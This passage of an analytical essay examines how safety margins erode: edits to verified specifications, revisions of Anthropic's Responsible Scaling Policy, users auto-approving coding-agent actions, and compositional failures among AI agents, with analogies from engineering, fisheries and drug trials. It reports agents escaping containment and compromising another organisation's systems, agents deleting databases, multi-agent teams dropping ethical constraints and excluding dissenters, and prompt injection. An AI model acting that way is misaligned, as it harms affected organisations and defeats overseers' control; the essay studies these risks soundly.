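Finally, none of these agents worked inside a formally verified envelope. The investment cap was a precise number that software could check, but the software only recorded violations. A verifier that blocked every trade above the cap would have prevented those violations, but it would not have shown whether the agent's later updates reduced safety in ways it did not check.

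### An experiment inside a verified envelope

The chemical plant from the fixed-envelope example could be simulated as a test. The agent chooses the temperature and buys the feedstock, and a verifier blocks any plan that its world model predicts will exceed 94 degrees. In the simulation, cheap feedstock also corrodes the vessel and lowers its real limit, but the verifier does not account for this. The agent can revise its memory, tools and workflow but has no access to the verifier, the specification or the sensors.

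Half of the agents would keep their updates, and the other half would start each week in their original state. Within each half, some agents would have a fixed output target and others a target that rises in small steps. If the updating agents and the reset agents lose margin to the real limit equally fast, the gap in the specification is enough to explain the loss. If the updating agents lose margin faster while all their plans pass verification, persistent updates have contributed to the loss in a way that the proof did not prevent.

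Measuring this requires separating changes in the agent from changes in the plant, because a corroded vessel has less margin whoever runs it. Every ten weeks, the researchers would copy each agent, place the copy in a new plant and run the same tests. They would write the tests before the first run and report all the results, which avoids SEABench's selection problem. If an agent became less safe, they could delete one saved note or tool at a time and repeat the tests. Das and colleagues traced failures to evolution as a whole, and they point out that blaming a particular update requires comparing the agent with one that differs only in that update.

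In the first version, if 10 percent of unchanged agents and 20 percent of updating agents crossed the limit, about 200 runs of each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A second version would add corrosion to the verifier's world model and specification. If the proof is sound and the model matches the simulator, no agent should cross the real limit, however much it has changed itself, so any crossing would reveal an error in the verifier or its model.

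## Tracking who can move the envelope

The agents in that proposed experiment have no access to the verifier or the specification. In a working plant somebody must have access, because vessels age, feedstocks change and engineers find mistakes in their models. Verifying a hard constraint may therefore only relocate drift instead of curing it, because the pressure that used to change daily behaviour can now change the definition of the envelope.

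A safety proof establishes that if the environment stays within the stated assumptions, the listed actions will keep the temperature below *L* for the next *T* hours, apart from stated exceptions, with a probability of failure of at most *p*. People choose every one of these terms. Loosening a term never invalidates an old proof or triggers an alarm in the verifier, because it produces a weaker statement that the old proof also proves. For example, a proof that the temperature stays below 96 degrees also proves that it stays below 98. After people loosen a term, the optimizer can search for a plan that uses the extra room. Ammann writes in ARIA's revised thesis that trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions as verification scales up.

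Who may edit each term depends on the company and the law. In a chemical plant, the division might look like this:

| Term | Example of a loosening | Who decides | Pressure on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of the world model | Leave out rare heatwaves | Modelling engineers | Cautious assumptions make proofs harder and plans less profitable |
| Harm threshold | Raise the maximum temperature | Safety managers, sometimes a regulator | Owners want output, and the regulator depends on the owners' data |
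| Covered actions | Treat maintenance commands as outside the proof | System designers | Every added action needs more verification |
| Time horizon | Prove safety for a day instead of a week | Verification team | Long proofs cost more and fail more often |
| Exceptions | Allow a higher temperature during start-up | Operations managers | Deadlines |
| Accepted probability of failure | Go from 0.1 to 1 percent | Executives or a regulator | Nobody notices the difference in daily work |

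The last row is partly political. Ammann thinks the people affected should help choose the acceptable level of risk, and ARIA has sought research on how they could do so.

### Three edits that halve a margin

Suppose the plant's vessel fails at 100 degrees, though nobody knows this, and the specification sets the harm threshold at 96. In the world model, hot weather can add up to 3 degrees. Each day's peak temperature also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the specification allows a 0.13 percent daily chance of passing the threshold, which requires another 3 degrees of room. The optimizer therefore runs the plant at 96 − 3 − 3 = 90 degrees, and the real margin is 10 degrees.

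Over two years, three different people each make one edit:

| Edit | Reason given | Temperature setting | Real margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90 | 10 |
| Cut the hot-weather allowance from 3 degrees to 1 | Two summers of records show no larger effect | 92 | 8 |
| Accept a 2.3 percent daily chance of passing the threshold, so 2 degrees of room are enough | A backup cools the vessel if it passes the threshold | 93 | 7 |
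| Raise the threshold from 96 to 98 | A laboratory test of the vessel's metal supports it | 95 | 5 |

A competent reviewer might approve any one of these edits. The verifier certifies the controller after each one, even though together they have halved the real margin. The person who raised the threshold may even have relied on the allowances for weather and random variation as a reserve, without knowing that colleagues had cut both.

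The risk can grow much faster than the margin shrinks. Suppose a heatwave adds the full 3 degrees. Under the original settings, the average daily peak would be 93 degrees, seven standard deviations below failure, and the risk would be negligible. After the edits, the average would be 98, and the peak would have a 2.3 percent chance of reaching 100 each day. If the days are independent and the backup does not act in time, a two-week heatwave has more than a 25 percent chance of destroying the vessel. The certificate is still correct, because it assumes that no such heatwave occurs.

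### Normalization of deviance in AI companies

The example shows that the definition of the envelope can itself drift. Whether this happens in practice depends on the organisation, and AI developers are a useful case because they write their own safety limits. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies have the same structural weaknesses as the organisations behind earlier disasters. It draws four mechanisms from Vaughan and later writers: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight.

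Their historical cases are *Challenger*, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The Boeing case is closest to an edited envelope. Boeing designed the flight-control software MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down only in rare, steeply pitched flight. During development, the company gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and assessors judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

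For AI, Barkett and colleagues point to competition between companies and between the United States and China, and to the use of benchmark scores and uneventful deployments as evidence of safety. They cite safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that products had taken priority, and note that companies define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to constrain them. This last point is the strongest because anyone can check it in the policies.

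Other parts of the evidence are thin. The paper's sources for the claim that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof include a 2014 book and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, both too old to contain evidence about today's companies. The paper also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another organisation's systems. That was a serious failure, but it does not show that anyone had loosened their standards beforehand.

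Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that the resignations and revised policies are consistent with normalization but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They add that the AI safety community is much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

One proposed test can partly distinguish learning from eroding standards when companies revise their safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and capability thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If standards are eroding, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that adjust the rules to competitors should become more entrenched.

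### Anthropic's revisions

The test needs a company that dates and explains its changes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The policy names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each one calls for. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers eight revisions, and the table combines it with details from Anthropic's announcements and an outside analysis:

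| Version | Loosened | Tightened or added | Anthropic's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Longer interval between full evaluations; no fixed safety buffer; wider competitor clause | Threshold for AI research ability; positive case that a model is far from each threshold | Experience with evaluations |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Additional weapons threshold | Practicality |
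| 2.2 (May 2025) | No required protection against sophisticated insiders | | The relevant threats do not depend on them |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Implied promise to pause removed; stricter security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports; public roadmap of safety goals | One company cannot meet the strictest requirements alone |
| 3.1–3.3 (April–May 2026) | Unclear, since a weapons threshold changed | Oversight trust can request external review | Clarity and oversight |
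| 3.4 (July 2026) | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted reports | Public notice of redactions | The threshold was hard to define; some information is sensitive |

Version 2.0 relaxed two requirements that Anthropic had missed. The company's reasons are plausible and look like learning from experience. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had led to rushed work, though it could have added evaluation staff instead. Some evaluations had also not been designed to establish the required buffer, a sixfold gap in scale between tested models and dangerous ones. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure because its methods could not support a confident estimate.

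The clause about competitors changed in the same version. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second policy let it consider lowering safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's changelog describes the most notable changes in version 2.0 but omits this one.

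Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must protect against, the same month Anthropic first activated that standard. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. Its argument concerns threats rather than competitors, but Anthropic cited no new finding for it in the changelog.

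Version 3.0 is the only revision that Anthropic explained mainly by competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action. The new policy also states that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

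Critics disagree about how much this changed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as abandoning many earlier commitments. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's employees had never presented the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and calls the shift to a conditional policy massive. Williams and Freund answer that the escape clause had always made it conditional, though they also think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. The change moved the declared limit on future models without affecting current operation.

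Williams and Freund also report an argument for the rewrite, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any strict threshold can thus create pressure to skew the measurement as well as to change the rule.

The proposed test is inconclusive because both sets of predictions came true. Competitor clauses became more prominent, but Anthropic also added thresholds and made them more precise. The timing of revisions will not help much either. If a rival releases a major model every two months, half of all randomly timed revisions will fall within a month after a release. With eight such revisions, there is a 36 percent chance that five or more will do so.

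The test also leaves out the possibility of a deliberate override. A company that announces it is giving up a commitment because of competition knows it is departing from it, so its decision is closer to an override than to normalization. The limit moves in either case, but training staff to notice gradual change would help only with normalization.

Events in November 2026 do not fit a simple account of erosion. Version 3.4 had ruled out counting the AI research threshold as met while overall progress was merely constant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that four months later Anthropic declared it met anyway, based on expected future models rather than current ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety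 measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that independent evaluators with employee-like access have begun work.

The record supports a modest version of the relocation claim. When Anthropic expected that it could not meet a requirement alone, it changed the requirement. But these policies were never formal constraints, and one company's history cannot show whether making a limit harder to break causes people to rewrite it more often. Testing that would require comparing teams with enforced limits to similar teams with advisory ones.

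### Users who approve actions automatically

Users as well as companies can change an envelope. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user by default to approve each action, but the user can turn this off. In effect, every user decides which actions need a check, and nobody reviews that decision.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users exercise that authority. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, according to the summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. Anthropic describes the shift as gradual and a sign of growing trust. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds.

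On its own, this looks like the marginal creep that Cook and Rasmussen described in hospitals. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. They may have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, which could be better oversight than approving every action without reading it.

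The data can't show whether it is. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Some were probably just changing a default they had never liked. The data don't include how many harmful actions went ahead without an interruption, or whether that number rises with experience. Interrupting also comes too late for an action that finishes in a second and cannot be undone, such as deleting a database.

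The security researcher Johann Rehberger is more pessimistic. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he argues that language models are unreliable and that software should therefore check their output before acting on it. Companies increasingly let the output trigger consequential actions directly. Most of the time nothing goes wrong. They reason that "it worked last time" and relax or skip human oversight, so temporary shortcuts become standard practice.

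Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post about Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes losses large enough to make headlines. An uneventful record is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was for the shuttle, because an attacker can wait until many companies depend on the same agent, whereas the timing of cold weather was unrelated to the value of a launch. Rehberger gives examples of agents that wiped a database or formatted a hard drive but no failure rates, so the essay explains how trust in agents could come to exceed their reliability but doesn't measure how far it has.

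### Controlling changes to the definition

The people who answer for output should not also control the specification. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This separates proposal from approval, though both still happen largely inside the company. Barkett and colleagues go further and want safety staff to be able to halt deployment without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. They acknowledge the difficulty that the expertise needed to judge a frontier system accumulates in the companies that build it. An independent owner of the specification may also be slow. One remedy is to let any responsible engineer tighten a limit immediately and require the owner's approval only to loosen one.

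Every loosening should come with a written reason that gives the new evidence, the person who asked for the change and the commercial benefit. For the cut in the hot-weather allowance, the reason would have to cite two summers of records as the evidence, and a reviewer could then ask whether either summer had been hot. Written reasons would also make the learning-versus-normalization test far more informative, because a researcher could check the evidence instead of inferring motives from dates. A loosening supported by adequate tests is a legitimate extension of the envelope.

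Exceptions need expiry dates, so that the old limit returns unless someone renews the exception. An expiry date alone is weak protection, because exceptions can be renewed repeatedly. Mulloy's waivers of the O-ring constraint each covered one launch, but he issued six in a row. Renewal should therefore require evidence produced since the last approval, such as a completed repair, and another uneventful period should not count.

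Finally, the log should record changes to limits separately from changes in behaviour, since a compliance record shows no change when both move together. Separate entries would let a reader see that the example plant became hotter because someone raised the threshold, and find out who raised it.

Parts of this already exist. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, and the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target dates of completed or modified goals. For verified systems, the tools that Ammann describes would store specifications and proofs with their full version history. They would also check during operation whether new observations still fit the world model, which could have caught the heatwave.

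## Dividing margin among components that all run at their limits

Controls on who may change a limit do not help if the limits were unsafe together from the start. Engineers usually divide a system's total margin among its parts, and a separate team designs and checks each part against its share. How the engineers added up the shares determines whether all the parts can safely use their full shares at once.

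### Two ways of adding deviations

Suppose five parts sit in a row inside a machine. Each may be up to 0.1 mm longer or shorter than intended, and the row fits if the total deviation stays within 0.25 mm. Worst-case addition assumes every part deviates fully in the same direction, which gives 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 mm, so the design fails. Root-sum-square addition squares the five allowances, adds them and takes the square root, which gives √0.05 ≈ 0.22 mm, so the design passes.

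If *n* parts each have an allowance of *T*, the total is *nT* in the worst case and √*n* × *T* by root-sum-square. For a given total, the root-sum-square method therefore permits allowances 2.2 times as large with five parts and ten times as large with a hundred. The method is appealing because looser parts are cheaper to make.

According to Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review written at Boeing, the method assumes that each part's deviation varies randomly around zero, nearly always stays within its allowance, and is independent of the other parts' deviations. Some parts are then long and others short, so the errors partly cancel. If the deviations also follow a bell curve, 99.73 percent of the assemblies stay within 0.22.

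The five parts could instead be five components of a plant, each run by an optimizer that earns more the further its component deviates in one direction. If each optimizer uses 90 percent of its allowance, the total deviation is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45, which is twice the statistical budget and well past the limit of 0.25, yet every component passes its own check. Under the root-sum-square assumptions, five deviations this large in the harmful direction would occur about once in two trillion assemblies. Scholz writes that a worst-case total "usually occurs only when it is realized deliberately", and an optimizer that profits from deviation has the same effect as someone deliberately picking the worst parts.

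The deviations were assumed to be independent and centred on zero, and that assumption failed. If either condition is false, the total can come close to 0.5. Components that average 0.09 will total about 0.45 even if their remaining scatter is independent. The total can also reach the full 0.5 when the components average zero but always move together.

Scholz knew that the assumption often fails in ordinary factories, where heat makes many parts expand together and worn tools shift the average. Some engineers compensate by multiplying the root-sum-square total by a factor such as 1.5, but that gives only 0.34 here. He also describes a compromise that adds the steady shifts in the worst-case way and the remaining scatter by root-sum-square. If each part's average may shift by a fraction η of its allowance, and its scatter shrinks so that it still stays within the allowance, the total is

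η*nT* + (1 − η)√*n* × *T*

This gives 0.47 when η is 0.9 and 0.251 when η is 0.1, so a steady push of only a tenth of the allowance in every component uses up the whole limit.

### Departments that draw on the same reserve

People's deviations can also push in the same direction, because everyone is under the same cost pressure. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster at Zeebrugge killed 193 people, according to the British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. Several separate decisions had each used some of the ship's stability margin. Rasmussen listed the excess cargo and passengers, as well as heavy equipment that the shipyard had added. Each department could see what it was saving but not how much stability the others had already used. Rasmussen's analysis contains no quantities, so it can't show how much each decision contributed.

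Layers of defence make this problem worse. The loss of one layer doesn't show at once, so the next person may assume that every layer is still in place. As Rasmussen pointed out, one person's safe limit therefore depends on what others have already done to the other defences.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a plant has three independent defences against overheating, each of which fails one time in ten, and overheating starts 20 times a year:

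| Defences working | Chance that an overheating event becomes an accident | Chance of a year without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 2 | 1% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 12% |

After losing one defence, the plant would still have no accidents in about four years out of five. A manager who then switches off another to save money may believe the risk per event rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, when it actually rises from 1 to 10 percent. Testing each defence separately would reveal the loss long before the accident record did.

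Rasmussen expected such defences to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates, until a normal variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident. He argued that if that variation had been prevented, something else would very likely have set off the accident later.

### Contracts between components

Engineers can write these dependencies down as assume-guarantee contracts. *Pacti* (2023) defines a contract as a pair (*A*, *G*) of assumptions and guarantees, which a component satisfies if it provides *G* whenever its environment meets *A*. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets, which also specify performance only under stated conditions. Each team can verify its own component, but someone then has to check that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee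 or from a reliable fact about the surroundings. If any assumption lacks this support, the proof for the whole system fails.

A reactor's controller guarantees a temperature of at most 94 degrees, assuming the cooler removes at least 50 kilowatts of heat. The cooler guarantees those 50 kilowatts, assuming it gets at least 20 kilowatts of electricity, and the grid connection guarantees the 20 kilowatts. This set of contracts holds, and no team has to look inside another team's component.

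If the electricity instead came from a generator that worked only while the reactor stayed below 94 degrees, the assumptions would be circular. All three contracts could then hold even if the generator, cooler and reactor had all failed. To rule this out, the engineers would have to prove that the system starts in a safe state and that each guarantee lasts at least one step longer than the assumptions behind it.

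Suppose two reactors share a backup cooler that can remove 60 kilowatts. Each reactor needs all 60 during a fault, and its contract assumes the backup has that capacity. A reviewer who checks the assumptions one at a time will find both true, but if both reactors have a fault at once, they need 120 kilowatts and get 60. The contracts state the backup's total capacity, but each reactor's proof holds only if 60 kilowatts are reserved for that reactor. If the contracts instead stated how much each reactor may draw, and the backup guaranteed only a combined draw of up to 60 kilowatts, the reviewer would find the conflict by comparing the contracts.

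If faults are independent, the conflict might stay hidden for a long time. If each reactor needs the backup on one day in a hundred, both need it on the same day about once in 27 years. But if optimizers are allowed to count the backup as ordinary capacity, both reactors could draw on it every hot afternoon when production pays well.

The same problem can affect AI agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose contract guarantees that it will issue refunds only within its authorised limit, assuming a policy service supplies valid authorisations. Five agents could each honour such a contract and together exceed the company's cap, much as the service agents did in the simulation by Ma and colleagues. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying arbitrary groups of agents from proofs about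 their members. It calls applying contracts to language models, whose outputs vary, an open challenge.

### Whether safe AI agents stay safe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that components can each keep their guarantees and still produce a forbidden result together. It considers two agents with one capability each and a forbidden result that requires both. For example, one agent can read customer records and the other can send emails outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that the logic is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks, 42.6 percent included a step that needed several capabilities at once. The structure is therefore common, but this figure doesn't measure how often the result is harmful.

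Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove more broadly that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that can run arbitrary programs, whether it will run a dangerous one. When memory and running time are bounded, such an algorithm exists, but the problem is still intractable in general. The title is stronger than the result, because engineers can still verify a particular component whose actions are restricted, such as the plant controller.

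Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied pairs of updates to different parts of one agent, such as its memory and its instructions. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another adds a bank account to those the group can access. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use the account, which nobody decided to allow.

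They counted a pair of updates only if the agent was safe without either update and with each one alone. The two updates together caused a violation in 22 of 157 such pairs on one benchmark (14 percent), 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third (1.5 percent). An agent that sometimes fails at random could also produce this pattern, so they checked the agent's actions for evidence that the violation depended on both updates. They also found 18 failures that needed three updates. In these cases every single update and every pair had been safe, so approving updates in pairs would not have caught them.

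Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With three kinds of component and *n* saved versions of each, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations across components, about a million when *n* is 100. Adding one more version of a single component then creates another 10,200. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks only the combinations active in the current task. It examined between 20 and 34 percent of proposed actions and left a failure rate of at most 1.27 percent.

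Teams of agents can also lose a constraint when they divide up the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams built from the same model on 12 business tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed cases in which an agent had refused the task. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to leave ethics out, and agents sometimes stopped emailing those that raised concerns.

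A newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap on the consulting tasks and on a hospital task, but the gap on a news-recommendation task stayed the same. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored low even when working alone. So the loss depends on the model and the task, and a team may still do poorly even if its agents do well alone.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the pattern of interaction matters more than the model. Shen and colleagues' results do not fit this well, since the gap depended little on structure across 90 sampled organisations but varied greatly with the model. The two findings may apply to different settings, as order could matter more when agents give opinions in sequence and early judgements spread. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related effect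 across nine language models, in which pressure to agree trapped groups of individually aligned agents in misaligned positions.

This evidence is weaker for verified components than for AI agents in general. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that such studies define alignment differently and that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Some of the failures may have come from flaws in individual agents that became visible only in a group.

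### Choosing how to share the margin

Return to the five components with a total limit of 0.25, and suppose that no component can physically deviate by more than 0.1. Each 0.01 of deviation saves £10 a day in one component and £2 a day in each of the other four. The owners could divide the limit in these ways:

| Method | Permitted deviation | Daily saving |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case allocation | 0.05 for each component | £90 |
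| Shared budget | Any split that totals at most 0.25 | £130 |
| Reserve held by one owner | 0.04 for each component, with 0.05 held back | £72, or up to £122 if the owner releases the reserve |

Worst-case allocation needs no communication between the components, and it keeps the total within the limit even when every optimizer uses its full share. Here it costs £40 a day more than the shared budget, because a component that gains little from its share can't give it to another. Each share also shrinks as components are added. Rasmussen warned that excessive margins are likely to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure, so the owners should expect requests to relax the shares. They can reduce the cost by using worst-case addition only for deviations that an optimizer controls, and root-sum-square for scatter that is actually independent.

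A shared budget gives margin to the components that gain most from it, but it depends on an accurate and current total. If two components both read that 0.02 is left and both take it, they exceed the limit, so each has to reserve its amount before acting. The system also needs a safe rule for when the record is unavailable, such as returning every component to 0.05. The optimizers will probably use the full 0.25 all the time, so any allowance for an error in the limit itself has to be subtracted before the total is divided.

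A reserve held by one owner covers surprises that none of the component teams modelled. Leaving it unused costs £58 a day compared with the shared budget. It also does little against a fault that develops faster than the owner can respond. The owner has to count every promised amount as spent, or two teams may rely on the same 0.05, as the two reactors relied on the same backup cooler. Each request for a release may be reasonable, but if the most profitable component receives the 0.05 every day, the plant is back at 0.25 with nothing in reserve. The owner should therefore take back one release before granting another.

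## Keeping a fixed reference for judging gradual change

Margin can also disappear over time if people compare each version of a system only with the previous one, because each comparison shows a small change rather than the total. To see the total, they need to compare the system with a reference point, which is a fixed earlier state or standard.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field treated the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation did the same with smaller stocks, so the field lost its original reference point. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. Older accounts could correct it, but scientists tended to dismiss them as anecdotes. Pauly gave the example of a colleague's grandfather, who was annoyed in the 1920s that bluefin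 tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, where the tuna later nearly disappeared.

Sarah Papworth and colleagues later divided the problem into generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what older people knew, and personal amnesia, in which people forget changes they lived through. A 2005 survey by Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for generational amnesia among 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and few of the young fishers realised large fish had ever been common. The second finding is better evidence, because the gap in species named partly reflects the longer time older fishers have had to watch stocks decline.

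Knowledge of past conditions can disappear faster in an organisation than in a fishing village. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about a third of the people who knew the original system remain after five years.

Even without turnover, people's reference for what is normal may reset within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analyzed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted posts about the weather in each county and week, and compared the temperature with that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Because some places and seasons had changed more than others since then, they could estimate whether an unusual temperature drew fewer posts where people had already experienced several years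 of it, after allowing for rain, humidity, cloud, season and the number of users.

When cold weather was 3°C colder than the reference, people at first commented on it more than usual, but they no longer did after more than five such years in a row. People seem to judge the weather against that of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four. Hot, humid weather seemed to become unremarkable even sooner, though that estimate is less precise.

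People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure. People had apparently come to expect the weather without coping with it any better. The number of posts is an indirect measure, though, because someone can remember milder winters and no longer think the cold worth mentioning. Moore and colleagues also caution that people may not get used to storms and floods in the same way.

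A reference that moves like this shows how fast something is changing but not how far it has changed. If a plant gets half a degree hotter every year and its managers always compare it with four years earlier, they will see a rise of 2 degrees each time, even after 20 years, when the plant is 10 degrees hotter than at the start. Moore and colleagues found the same effect when they applied their estimate to high-emissions climate projections. The United States becomes much hotter over this century compared with 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warm compared with the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than expected.

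### What chained comparison permits

An approval rule can have the same weakness. If a rule accepts any version that performs at most 2 percent worse than the last one, the share of the original performance left after 20 steps can be as low as

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

This is the worst case, and as with the plant's five components, reaching it takes a steady push in one direction. If ten of the steps lost 2 percent and the other ten gained 2 percent, 99.6 percent would remain.

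Small steps are also hard to detect. Suppose the original system passes 90 percent of its tests, and each step lowers the pass rate by 2 percent of its current value. The first step lowers it to 88.2 percent, and engineers would need about 4,700 tests of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. After 20 steps the system passes 60 percent, and engineers would need only about 30 tests of each version to detect the difference from the original. A company that still has the original can therefore detect the decline quickly, even though it could have missed every step by comparing each version only with the one before it.

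### Biocreep

Drug researchers call this kind of decline biocreep. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so a company may run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is safer or easier to take. But if drug B passes a trial against drug A, and drug C then passes one against drug B, nobody has compared C with A or with a placebo. Effectiveness can decline with each new drug until doctors are prescribing one that works no better than a placebo.

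*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to see how often biocreep would lead to the approval of an ineffective drug. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo. The other ten each compared a new drug with an approved one, usually the one with the best estimated effect, and the new drug had to keep at least half of that effect. Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In the worst setting, 6 percent of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in most settings none did.

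Chains approved an ineffective drug more often, up to 16.3 percent of the time, when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95 to 45 percent over the chain, because the drugs then worked less well than their earlier trials indicated. In one such setting, Everson-Stewart and Emerson also made the typical new drug slightly weaker than the current standard, and the rate rose from zero to 23 percent. Of their simulations, this is the closest to the steady pressure in Rasmussen's diagram. Chains that approved an ineffective drug also tended to start with a trial that had exaggerated the first drug's effect, so an inaccurate fixed reference can distort every later comparison.

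Careless non-inferiority trials make bad drugs easier to approve, because patients who end up taking the other group's treatment make the two groups look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* notes that when 10 percent of patients switch, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

Reviews of real trials are more reassuring. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *New Drug Approval* (2010) found no evidence of biocreep in the trials behind 18 drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved on non-inferiority evidence. Some of the comparison drugs had been approved on the basis of comparisons with another drug, so there were short chains. But FDA officials told the auditors that later trials would most likely keep the old comparison drug unless the new one proved superior. The agency had also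 noted that one of the 18 would be unsuitable as a comparison drug in future. However, GAO examined how companies had designed the trials and did not measure whether successive drugs worked less well.

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments did better than the old ones on average. They concluded that biocreep was not imminent, "at least on average". Gladstone and Vach (2014), in a later study from the same Freiburg institute, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the tolerances themselves in 174 trials, with less reassuring results. If 69 percent of the treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the existing ones, a treatment that passed a typical trial would still have a 56 percent chance of being worse.

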